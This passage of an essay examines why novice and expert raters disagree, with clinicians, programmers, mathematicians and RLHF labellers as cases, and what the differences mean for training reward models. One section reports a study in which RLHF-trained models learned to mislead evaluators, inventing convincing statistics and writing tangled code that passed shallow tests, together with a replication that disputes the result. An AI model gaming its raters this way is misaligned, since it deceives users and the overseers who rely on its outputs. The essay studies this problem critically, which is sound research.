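The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can learn to value something for good reasons, even though they can't fully appreciate those reasons beforehand. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, so its beauty can't be her whole reason for listening, and she may need the prospect of a good mark to keep going. But she also senses that her present view of the music is inadequate, and she hopes to hear what others hear in it.

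For Callard, such a student is working towards a value that she only partly understands, and her later understanding makes sense of her earlier efforts. An ambitious person, by contrast, pursues something whose value she already grasps, such as money. A reader who joins a poetry course to understand Whitman is aspiring, and might reasonably call her new taste an improvement. A crowd worker who learns to pick the experts' favorite poems to earn a bonus is only being ambitious. Her votes would look the same as the reader's, but they wouldn't show that she had discovered anything about poetry.

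L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), is more doubtful that people can judge such changes in advance. She writes that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as the taste of durian fruit. Some of these also change what a person cares about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful and that humans can't understand. But becoming a vampire may be what makes people glad to be one, so their testimony doesn't show that a human has reason to accept.

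Like Paul's vampires, trained readers who recommend their training may have discovered something valuable, or the training may have led them to value it. Paul suggests that someone facing a transformative choice should ask whether she wants to find out what she would become. A developer who trains raters makes that choice for the many users who haven't had the training.

Most changes in raters' judgements don't require a change in their standards. A football player who learns that tape can cut off his circulation doesn't need new values to act on that fact, because he already wanted to keep his fingers. Three years in a writing programme is more likely to change a rater's standards than ten minutes with a list of factual errors.

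### Evidence that a new judgement is a correction

The strongest evidence would come from asking a rater, before she is informed or trained, what she wants from an answer and what would make her reject it. If she writes "I wouldn't follow advice that could hurt me" and later rejects an answer because she has learned that the dose it recommends is dangerous, she is applying her old standard to a new fact. If she writes that she wants a story to make her cry, but after a course she prefers one for its restraint, her standard has probably changed.

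People can't always list their reasons in advance. A reader who has never thought about clichés might see the same metaphor in ten stories and immediately agree that it had stopped meaning anything to her. Researchers could show these examples to untrained readers too. If the examples alone change many readers' minds, the course may mostly have helped its students notice something that other readers would also care about.

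Researchers could also assign students at random to teachers with opposite tastes. One teacher might prefer plain prose and the other ornate prose, but both would train students to notice the same features. If both classes came to prefer the same passages, the students would probably have learned to see something in the writing that they had missed before. If each class adopted its teacher's taste, the course would have changed their standards.

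A trained rater should also be able to explain what she used to enjoy in the output she no longer prefers. If she can still enjoy it but now prefers something else, she comes close to Mill's competent judge. If she can no longer see why anyone would like it, she may have lost one ability while gaining another.

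## Disagreement among experts, and between their choices and their criteria

According to the skill explanation, novices fall short of a standard that experts share, so it can't apply to questions on which experts have no shared standard. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored advice to managers on a five-point scale, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only .158. A novice whose scores correlated at .16 with an expert's would agree with that expert about as much as another expert does on average.

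The 16 experts may still have had something in common, since by the Spearman-Brown formula the average scores of two such panels would correlate at about .75. Novices could fall short of the panel's average view, but one expert's scores would be a poor measure of that view.

An expert's choice can also conflict with their own scores on specific criteria. A clinician may choose one answer but score the other higher for safety, and a developer who collects only the choice would miss this.

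### Clinicians' choices and their own safety scores

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries judged answers from 13 language models to clinical questions. They made 26,804 choices between two answers without knowing which models had written them. The same clinicians also gave more than 376,000 scores for separate qualities, on a scale from −2 to +2. A negative score for harmlessness or accuracy means that the answer could mislead someone or endanger a patient.

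For 5,168 of the choices, the researchers could compare the scores that the same clinician had given both answers.

| Quality | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because 46% of the chosen answers were no more harmless than the rejected ones. But nearly all of these were ties. When a clinician gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, she chose the more harmless one 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure is 97%. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to choose on some other ground, and can reasonably choose the clearer one.

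Training a reward model on the ties could still lead it to score style above safety. In about one choice in five, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety-related quality.

The clinicians' choices may also match their scores partly because someone who likes an answer overall may score it generously on everything. The study had no answer key to check the scores against. The clinicians agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which weakens the case for treating accuracy as the experts' common standard.

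In the comparison between models, clinicians preferred GPT-OSS to every other model, although 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were negative, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. However, the models answered different questions, because each specialty chose which models to test, and some models had to interpret images of heart traces, which nearly all of them did badly. Across the 12 models with published figures, preference scores have almost no correlation with the rates of negative harmlessness scores (about −.06), although the paper's chart gives a stronger correlation. None of these figures shows which model would be safer on the same questions.

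### Length, completeness and caution

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured this with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features predict no better than a coin toss and 1 when they predict every choice with certainty.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | .551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | .588 |
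| Refusing to answer or escalating the case | .0002 |
| All of these | .731 |

The researchers call length, clarity and completeness surface features, and conclude that these explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. But completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe. Each group of features also predicts most of what the other does, since adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the figure only from .551 to .731.

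The preferred answers tended to be longer. The researchers analyzed length together with clarity and completeness, so their results don't show whether clinicians liked length itself or the extra information that came with it.

Cautious behaviour predicted almost nothing about clinicians' choices, but this does not rule out a bias against models that refuse to answer. Refusals made up only about 1% to 5% of answers, depending on how the researchers divided the data, so they could explain only a few choices even if clinicians rejected every refusal they saw.

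### Fast choices by clinicians

In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians entered their own medical questions on a website and compared answers from two unnamed models, making 1,571 judgements. In a separate analysis of length, the preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others.

The researchers then added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so an answer's chance of winning depended on its style as well as the model that wrote it. Length no longer had a statistically significant effect. The models' ratings with and without this adjustment correlated at .96, although the top-ranked model dropped to third.

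This is good evidence that length did not create the overall ranking, but weaker evidence that clinicians ignore length, because the margin of error includes both zero and a moderate preference for longer answers. Formatting did matter. Answers with more bold text won significantly more often, and those with more lists won less often.

The clinicians made half their choices in 55 seconds or less. Two answers of typical length total about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which most people need at least five minutes to read. Unless the clinicians did most of their reading while the models were still generating the answers, many of them must have skimmed. Experts can skim more safely than novices because they know where to look for a wrong dose, but bold text helps most when someone is skimming.

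Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their judgements. About a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. They may still have valued accuracy as much as detail or more, since a clinician who thought both answers were correct had no reason to mention it. Clinicians also apparently weigh qualities differently for different tasks. Clarity and presentation made up 60% of the reasons given for questions about communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75% for paperwork, though these percentages come from small numbers of comments.

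Wu and Aji's non-expert crowd workers also favoured longer answers. The clinicians' choices suggest that expertise doesn't remove the attraction of length and formatting. Wu and Aji knew which answers contained errors, but MedArena has no answer key, so nobody can say how often a clinician chose a worse answer because it looked better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers could win.

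### Criteria that don't predict the scores

If experts apply a definite standard, they might be able to write it down for others to use. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* tested this with nine experts in language technology and IT, who had scored computer-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later described their backgrounds and the criteria they had used. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert and counted how often its score exactly matched the expert's.

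Adding an expert's stated criteria to the information about her background improved the match for one expert, made no difference for another, and worsened it for the other seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been rationalisations. Or the model may have been bad at using written criteria, which the researchers can't rule out because they tried only one model and one method of adding the criteria.

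Experts also scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, but the percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. The one-point changes could also be noise rather than a change in the experts' standards.

The model matched the experts' scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. The researchers attribute this to innovativeness being more subjective. But random guessing would do better than 4% even on a ten-point scale, so the model must have consistently scored innovativeness too high or too low. We can infer little from this fault in the model about whether the experts had a clear idea of innovation.

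### Ranking phrases and assigning them to levels

A study of language teaching shows experts contradicting themselves more clearly. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina, 2022), 27 learners of Swedish and 23 professionals, such as teachers and examiners, judged how hard 180 Swedish phrases are to understand by picking the easiest and hardest of four at a time. Three of the professionals, who specialised in the European scale of language levels, then assigned every phrase to one of its six levels.

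| Judgements compared | Result in the three sets of phrases |
|---|---|
| Rankings by learners and by the other professionals | correlations of .92 to .95 |
| Rankings by learners and by the three specialists | correlations of .81 to .93 |
| Levels assigned by the three specialists | all three chose the same level for 13% to 22% of phrases |

The learners agreed very closely with the professionals. They knew from experience what learners find difficult, and the phrases ranged from beginner to advanced level, so many of the differences were easy to see.

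The specialists disagree about levels partly because they set the boundaries between levels differently. Two teachers may agree that one phrase is harder than another but disagree about whether the harder phrase belongs in an intermediate course. Asking them only which phrase is harder would not reveal that disagreement. Similarly, two clinicians could agree about which of two answers is safer but disagree about whether it is safe enough to give a patient.

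Different dividing lines can't explain why specialists contradicted their own rankings, because moving a line doesn't change the order of the phrases. One specialist was very consistent, with correlations of .89 to .93 between the two methods, while another's ranged from .52 to .80. Sorting 60 phrases into six levels creates many ties, which lowers the correlations a little, but this affected all three specialists.

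The consistent specialist spent about 90 minutes assigning levels to each set of 60 phrases, while the other two spent 15 to 20 minutes, so haste may explain some of their inconsistency. Alfter and colleagues suggest instead that the consistent specialist had more experience with the scale. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Programmers who see the same difference

Experts may also disagree when they have all noticed the same thing. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering experience. The dataset contained 2,944 pairs of programs, and both programs in a pair were intended to solve the same problem. The programs differed mainly in one respect:

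- **Commenting** is how many explanatory notes the code contains.
- **Modularity** is how far the programmer has divided the code into separate functions.
- **Complexity** is how quickly the program's running time and memory use grow as it receives more data.
- **Readability** is how easy the code is to follow, which the researchers measured by combining features such as line length and the number of loops.

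Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two people choosing ratings at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts differed by 1.93 points on commenting, 1.81 on modularity, 1.67 on complexity and 1.49 on readability.

Lack of skill is unlikely to explain these gaps. Before starting, each expert had to identify differences of this kind in eight pairs of programs without a mistake. During the task, each pair came with a description of how the programs differed. In one pair, all three experts could see that one program had few comments and the other had a comment on nearly every step, but two preferred the first and the third strongly preferred the second.

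The experts were not necessarily choosing at random, even on commenting, because people with firm but opposite tastes can disagree just as much. Showing them some pairs a second time would have helped to distinguish random choices from firm tastes.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different purposes. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said the importance of all four qualities depended on the project's or company's requirements. Mokhova and colleagues also found that some experts may have judged a program's complexity by its worst case and others by its average case. A program that is usually fast but occasionally very slow might suit a photo album but not a pacemaker.

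The researchers chose not to calculate kappa or a similar statistic because they considered the preferences subjective, with no correct choice for the experts to agree on.

### Mathematicians' judgements of proofs

Experts can disagree even about whether a proof is valid, a question that seems to have a correct answer. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged an argument from undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially about whether it was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

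Some of the mathematicians who accepted the argument may have missed a gap in it. This would explain why those who rejected it were more confident, since they could point to something specific. It would not explain the difference between pure and applied mathematicians, unless applied mathematicians are worse at checking elementary calculus. It is more likely that applied mathematicians accept proofs that leave more unstated, which is a difference in standards.

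A mathematician's standard can also change with the supposed author. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether researchers attributed them to a mathematician or to a student. A reader may trust a colleague to know how to fill a gap but want a student to show that she knows. In that case, the reader is checking whether the argument works when a colleague wrote it, and whether the writer understands it when a student did.

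Mathematicians disagree even more openly about what makes a proof good. In Inglis and Aberdein's *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, 112 mathematicians rated how well twenty adjectives described one proof from a book of famously neat ones. *As Thurston Says* describes three groups of raters: one found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third gave it low ratings for everything. The researchers found no significant link between these opinions and a mathematician's field or career stage.

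Mathematicians may still share a standard of validity despite these disputes. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the proofs using ordinary methods were valid, but split over one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians also broadly agree on how to describe what a proof is.

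Mathematicians can agree on a description of proof and still apply it differently to unusual cases, just as the critics Hume described all praised elegance but disagreed about which works had it. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) argues that mathematicians have several standards of proof, mostly unstated, that they learn through practice. This practice would prepare them better to judge ordinary proofs than to judge a picture offered as a proof.

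### When experts agree

Experts often agree closely even without an answer key. The 38 mathematicians in Mejía Ramos and colleagues' study largely agreed on which proofs explained a result best, and the MFA readers mostly rejected the same prompted AI passages. Such agreement shows that experts share a standard that novices might fail to meet, though it may come from shared training rather than sharper perception.

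Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that a question is a matter of taste, because some of them may be mistaken. The developers in CodePrefBench usually overlooked security holes that an automatic checker had found. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists mistakes and differences in competence among the reasons mathematicians disagree about proofs. It adds that a student who disagrees with a senior mathematician often won't argue very strongly, so apparent agreement can be deference.

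Pointing out what someone may have missed works as a test on experts as well as novices. A mathematician who has accepted a proof will usually change her mind if she is shown a false step, but if she is told that the proof relies on a picture, she may reply that she had already noticed.

It also helps to ask experts whether they expect competent colleagues to disagree. An expert who does probably knows that she is applying one of several reasonable standards. Weber and Czocher's mathematicians knew that many others might not share their view of the picture and the computer-assisted argument. The developers who missed the security holes were highly confident, so they apparently didn't know there was anything to dispute.

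Experts can disagree even on narrow questions. The two experts in Chi and colleagues' study agreed much less about whether a reply endorsed a person's account of events than about whether it soothed that person, though the margin of error for agreement on endorsement is wide. A rater can recognise comfort from the words of the reply, but to recognise endorsement she has to decide whether the reply claims more about an absent person's motives than anyone could know, and two careful readers may decide differently.

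Whether a novice falls short of an expert standard therefore depends on how far experts agree about the quality being judged. Nearly every doctor would reject an answer that gives a wrong dose, so a novice who misses the error falls short of a standard that doctors share. But a novice who likes a comment on every line of code agrees with some professional programmers and disagrees with others.

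## Rater agreement in RLHF projects, and what models learn from novice labels

AI developers have often checked their raters against experts, but in the early projects the experts were usually the developers themselves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a hired labeller agreed on the best summary of a Reddit post only 38% of the time. They were choosing from several summaries, so chance agreement was below 50%. The mismatch still affected the trained model, which mostly copied from the original text because the labellers liked summaries that did.

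### Labellers trained to agree with researchers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues treated their own judgement as the standard and hired people to apply it. They compared summaries themselves, wrote instructions, and told new labellers which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. They kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest.

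On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real. These rates show that people can learn to choose as researchers do, but not what an untrained novice would choose, because the researchers had removed people who disagreed with them too often.

The remaining disagreement looks mostly like noise. In the training data, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with researchers about as often. This would happen if labellers and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time and made their errors independently. A majority of three labellers would then pick the better summary 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues pooled three labels, agreement with researchers rose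 to 77%. Pooling would have helped less if the labellers had shared a preference that the researchers did not.

Some disagreements were still about what matters in a summary. In one post, a woman worried that trying on wedding dresses would make her cry about not having a mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers had already partly decided which should count more, because their instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy.

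Stiennon and colleagues also investigated a surprising result, that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the dataset's reference summaries. The labellers had good reasons for this preference. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which it was strong, they found that 13 of the reference summaries omitted a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

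When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about this figure. As in SummEval's second round, some people may just have given in to others.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, reports only how often labellers agreed with one another. Those who supplied the training data had passed a screening test and agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Neither rate measures how often the labellers were right, because labellers who all miss the same error still agree.

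The InstructGPT researchers also told labellers to put helpfulness first during training when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeller could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in the evaluation without changing her standards.

Outsiders could rarely study such disagreements. As Zhang and colleagues point out, earlier public preference datasets, including one that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022, either had one rater per comparison or merged several raters' answers into one label.

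### Crowd votes checked against experts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The votes produce a widely cited ranking of models. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the researchers behind the site asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons that visitors had already voted on. The students, whom the paper calls experts, spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine.

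Crowd and expert choices matched 73% to 83% of the time, which the researchers considered high. But every comparison was between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, and all the raters usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo, so they would often have agreed by chance. The table estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chose GPT-4-Turbo.

| Weaker model | Raters compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
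|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |

These kappas are rough because the agreement rates and win rates may treat ties differently. Still, the crowd evidently agreed with the experts much more about which model was better than about which comparisons that model lost.

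The researchers attribute most of the gap between the crowd (the visitors) and the experts (the students) to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If so, the gap fits the skill explanation, although the students' main advantage may have been having time and a search engine. But the visitors had written the prompts and knew what they wanted, so a student who marked a vote as mistaken may sometimes have misunderstood the request.

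A ranking can be reliable even when individual votes are not. In *VisionArena* (2024), a similar project for models that answer questions about images, users agreed with PhD students on 72% of comparisons without ties, while the students agreed with one another on 77%. Model scores based on the two groups' votes correlated at .88.

Raters agree more when everyone can see what matters. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people judged animations in which moving dots represent a human body. The public agreed with two experts, both language-model researchers, 84% to 89% of the time. People don't need that training to notice that a figure isn't walking properly.

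### Rankings by professionals

Some companies now publish separate expert rankings. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, launched one in November 2025 that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one, using data from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465. In the expert ranking they scored 1545 and 1440, which gives Opus a 65% chance of winning a direct comparison.

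LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards. But the expert ranking also uses harder prompts, which could reveal differences between two models even if novices did the voting. Models that reason at length before answering tended to do better in the expert ranking, as one would expect if prompt difficulty were part of the cause. To separate the two effects, LMArena would have to ask novices to vote on the experts' prompts.

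In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons from Scale AI's chat application. They found that a user's profession helped predict which model she preferred, even after accounting for style and prompt topic. In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers favoured the Claude 4.5 models more than other users did.

Two coding prompts can share a topic and still be very different. Gu and colleagues found that engineers asked more often about infrastructure and security, while other users asked more about spreadsheets and image recognition. A model that is better at securing a server could win more of the engineers' votes even if the two groups agreed about every answer. The statistical test also shows that the effect of profession is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

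### Split votes and reward models

Raters often disagree even when they aren't grouped by profession. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases in which raters had at most a slight preference. Besides length and errors, they identified causes such as formatting, which played a part in 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts, which played a part in 20% and 22%, respectively. In one ambiguous prompt, a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. The model described such a server in one answer, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions.

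A Bradley-Terry reward model makes about equally confident predictions whether raters agreed or split, so Zhang and colleagues tried a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range predicts that people will disagree about the answer. The researchers tested how often the model ranked a randomly chosen pair of answers that divided raters as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed. On MultiPref, it did so 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. Both models predicted individual raters' choices equally well.

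Measuring rater disagreement helps a developer find comparisons that need a closer look, but it doesn't show why the raters disagree. Half of them may have spotted an error, or half may dislike bullet points. The method also misses errors that nearly every rater overlooks.

### A pool made mostly of novices

In the earlier example, experts pick the correct but plain answer 73% of the time and novices pick it 35% of the time. If a developer pools their votes and 80% of the raters are novices, the correct answer gets 0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 35%, or about 43% of the votes.

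| Experts in the pool | Votes for the correct answer | Its lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20% | 43% | −0.30 |
| 39.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 54% | +0.16 |
| 100% | 73% | +0.99 |

The correct answer is likely to win a majority only if experts make up more than about 39% of the pool. In the 80% novice pool, it has about a 7% chance of winning with 101 votes and about a one-in-a-million chance with 1,001.

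The calculation covers only one kind of comparison. Novices choose correctly when the error is obvious or when the correct answer is also more polished, so a reward model trained on a wide range of pairs may still learn to value correctness. But it will undervalue correctness in cases where novices can't see it.

### Models that learn to convince

Training can make this problem worse, because the model adapts to whatever raters reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

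In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

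| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators spent at least as long on the new outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. On reading tasks, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics, and contradicted itself less. On programming tasks, it wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's clearer program passed 58%, but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

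Wen and colleagues asked only whether outputs were correct and paid more for right answers, so a difference in taste can't explain these mistakes. Lack of time could explain them, since nobody can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts would have avoided the same mistakes.

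A confident tone can have a similar effect to invented evidence. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, as finding that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. This is a mistake if the rater judges the answer correct because it sounds confident, but a matter of taste if the rater only enjoys the style.

### A failed replication

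Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the program cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

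Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates it.

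The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did approve more wrong answers, but it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would produce a model that misleads people so often. A reward model that isn't given the story resembles a novice who can't check anything and has to judge an argument by how it sounds. Most novices can check something, and the repeated experiment suggests that even a reward model trained on general preference data can favor correct answers when it has the evidence. The original result therefore applies better to subjects where raters have almost no way to find errors.

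### Choosing a remedy

Developers could easily choose a remedy if they knew why novices disagreed with experts. Usually they have to guess, and some wrong guesses do more harm than others.

Suppose the users resemble the pool in the example, with four novices for every expert, and the developer must train the model to give either the correct but plain answer or the polished but wrong one. Once they saw the error, 73% of all users would prefer the correct answer if novices lack only skill, but only 43% would if novices have different standards.

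| Why novices choose differently | Users let down by the correct answer | Users let down by the polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the error | 27% | 73% |
| They see it and don't mind | 57% | 43% |

A developer who mistakes a missed error for a matter of taste lets down an extra 46% of users, compared with an extra 15% for the opposite mistake. On these numbers, the correct answer is the better choice if the developer thinks the skill explanation is at least about 24% likely. This calculation ignores how badly each user is affected. The case for the correct answer is much stronger when the error is a wrong dose, while a poem may have no error to miss.

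The simplest way to favour the experts is to give their votes more weight. In a pool with 20% experts, each expert vote would have to count about 2.6 times as much as a novice vote for the correct answer to win. This is easy if the developer already knows who the experts are, but if the groups differ in taste, it imposes a minority's taste on everyone else. It can also fail when the disagreement is noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve their reward model.

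Helping novices find errors is safer because the developer learns something even if the skill explanation is wrong. If novices still prefer the polished answer after seeing its error, this shows that their standards differ from experts'. However, every comparison requires extra time and tools. Novices may also defer to the assistant, in which case the developer pays for labels that only repeat its opinion.

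Separate reward models for different audiences make sense when the audiences really differ in taste or need, as when professors want brief proofs and students want detailed ones. They do the most harm if the skill explanation is true, because a model trained only on patients' choices would learn to write answers that hide medical errors from patients, and would then give those answers to patients. Each reward model also has less training data, and the system has to work out which audience a user belongs to.

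If raters are answering different questions, the simplest remedy is to state the question, for example by having experts write a checklist for each task. In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), professionals including doctors wrote both the prompts and the criteria for judging the answers. Written criteria also show whose standard the model is following.

But a clearer question doesn't help raters who miss the errors. Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed them even when they scored accuracy separately. Criteria can also leave out things experts care about but don't think to write down, so a model trained on an incomplete checklist may satisfy every item and still produce an answer no expert would choose.

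A model could settle many ambiguous requests by asking the user what she wants, but current evaluations may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues looked at six ambiguous prompts from a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The answer asking for clarification lost in five of the six cases.
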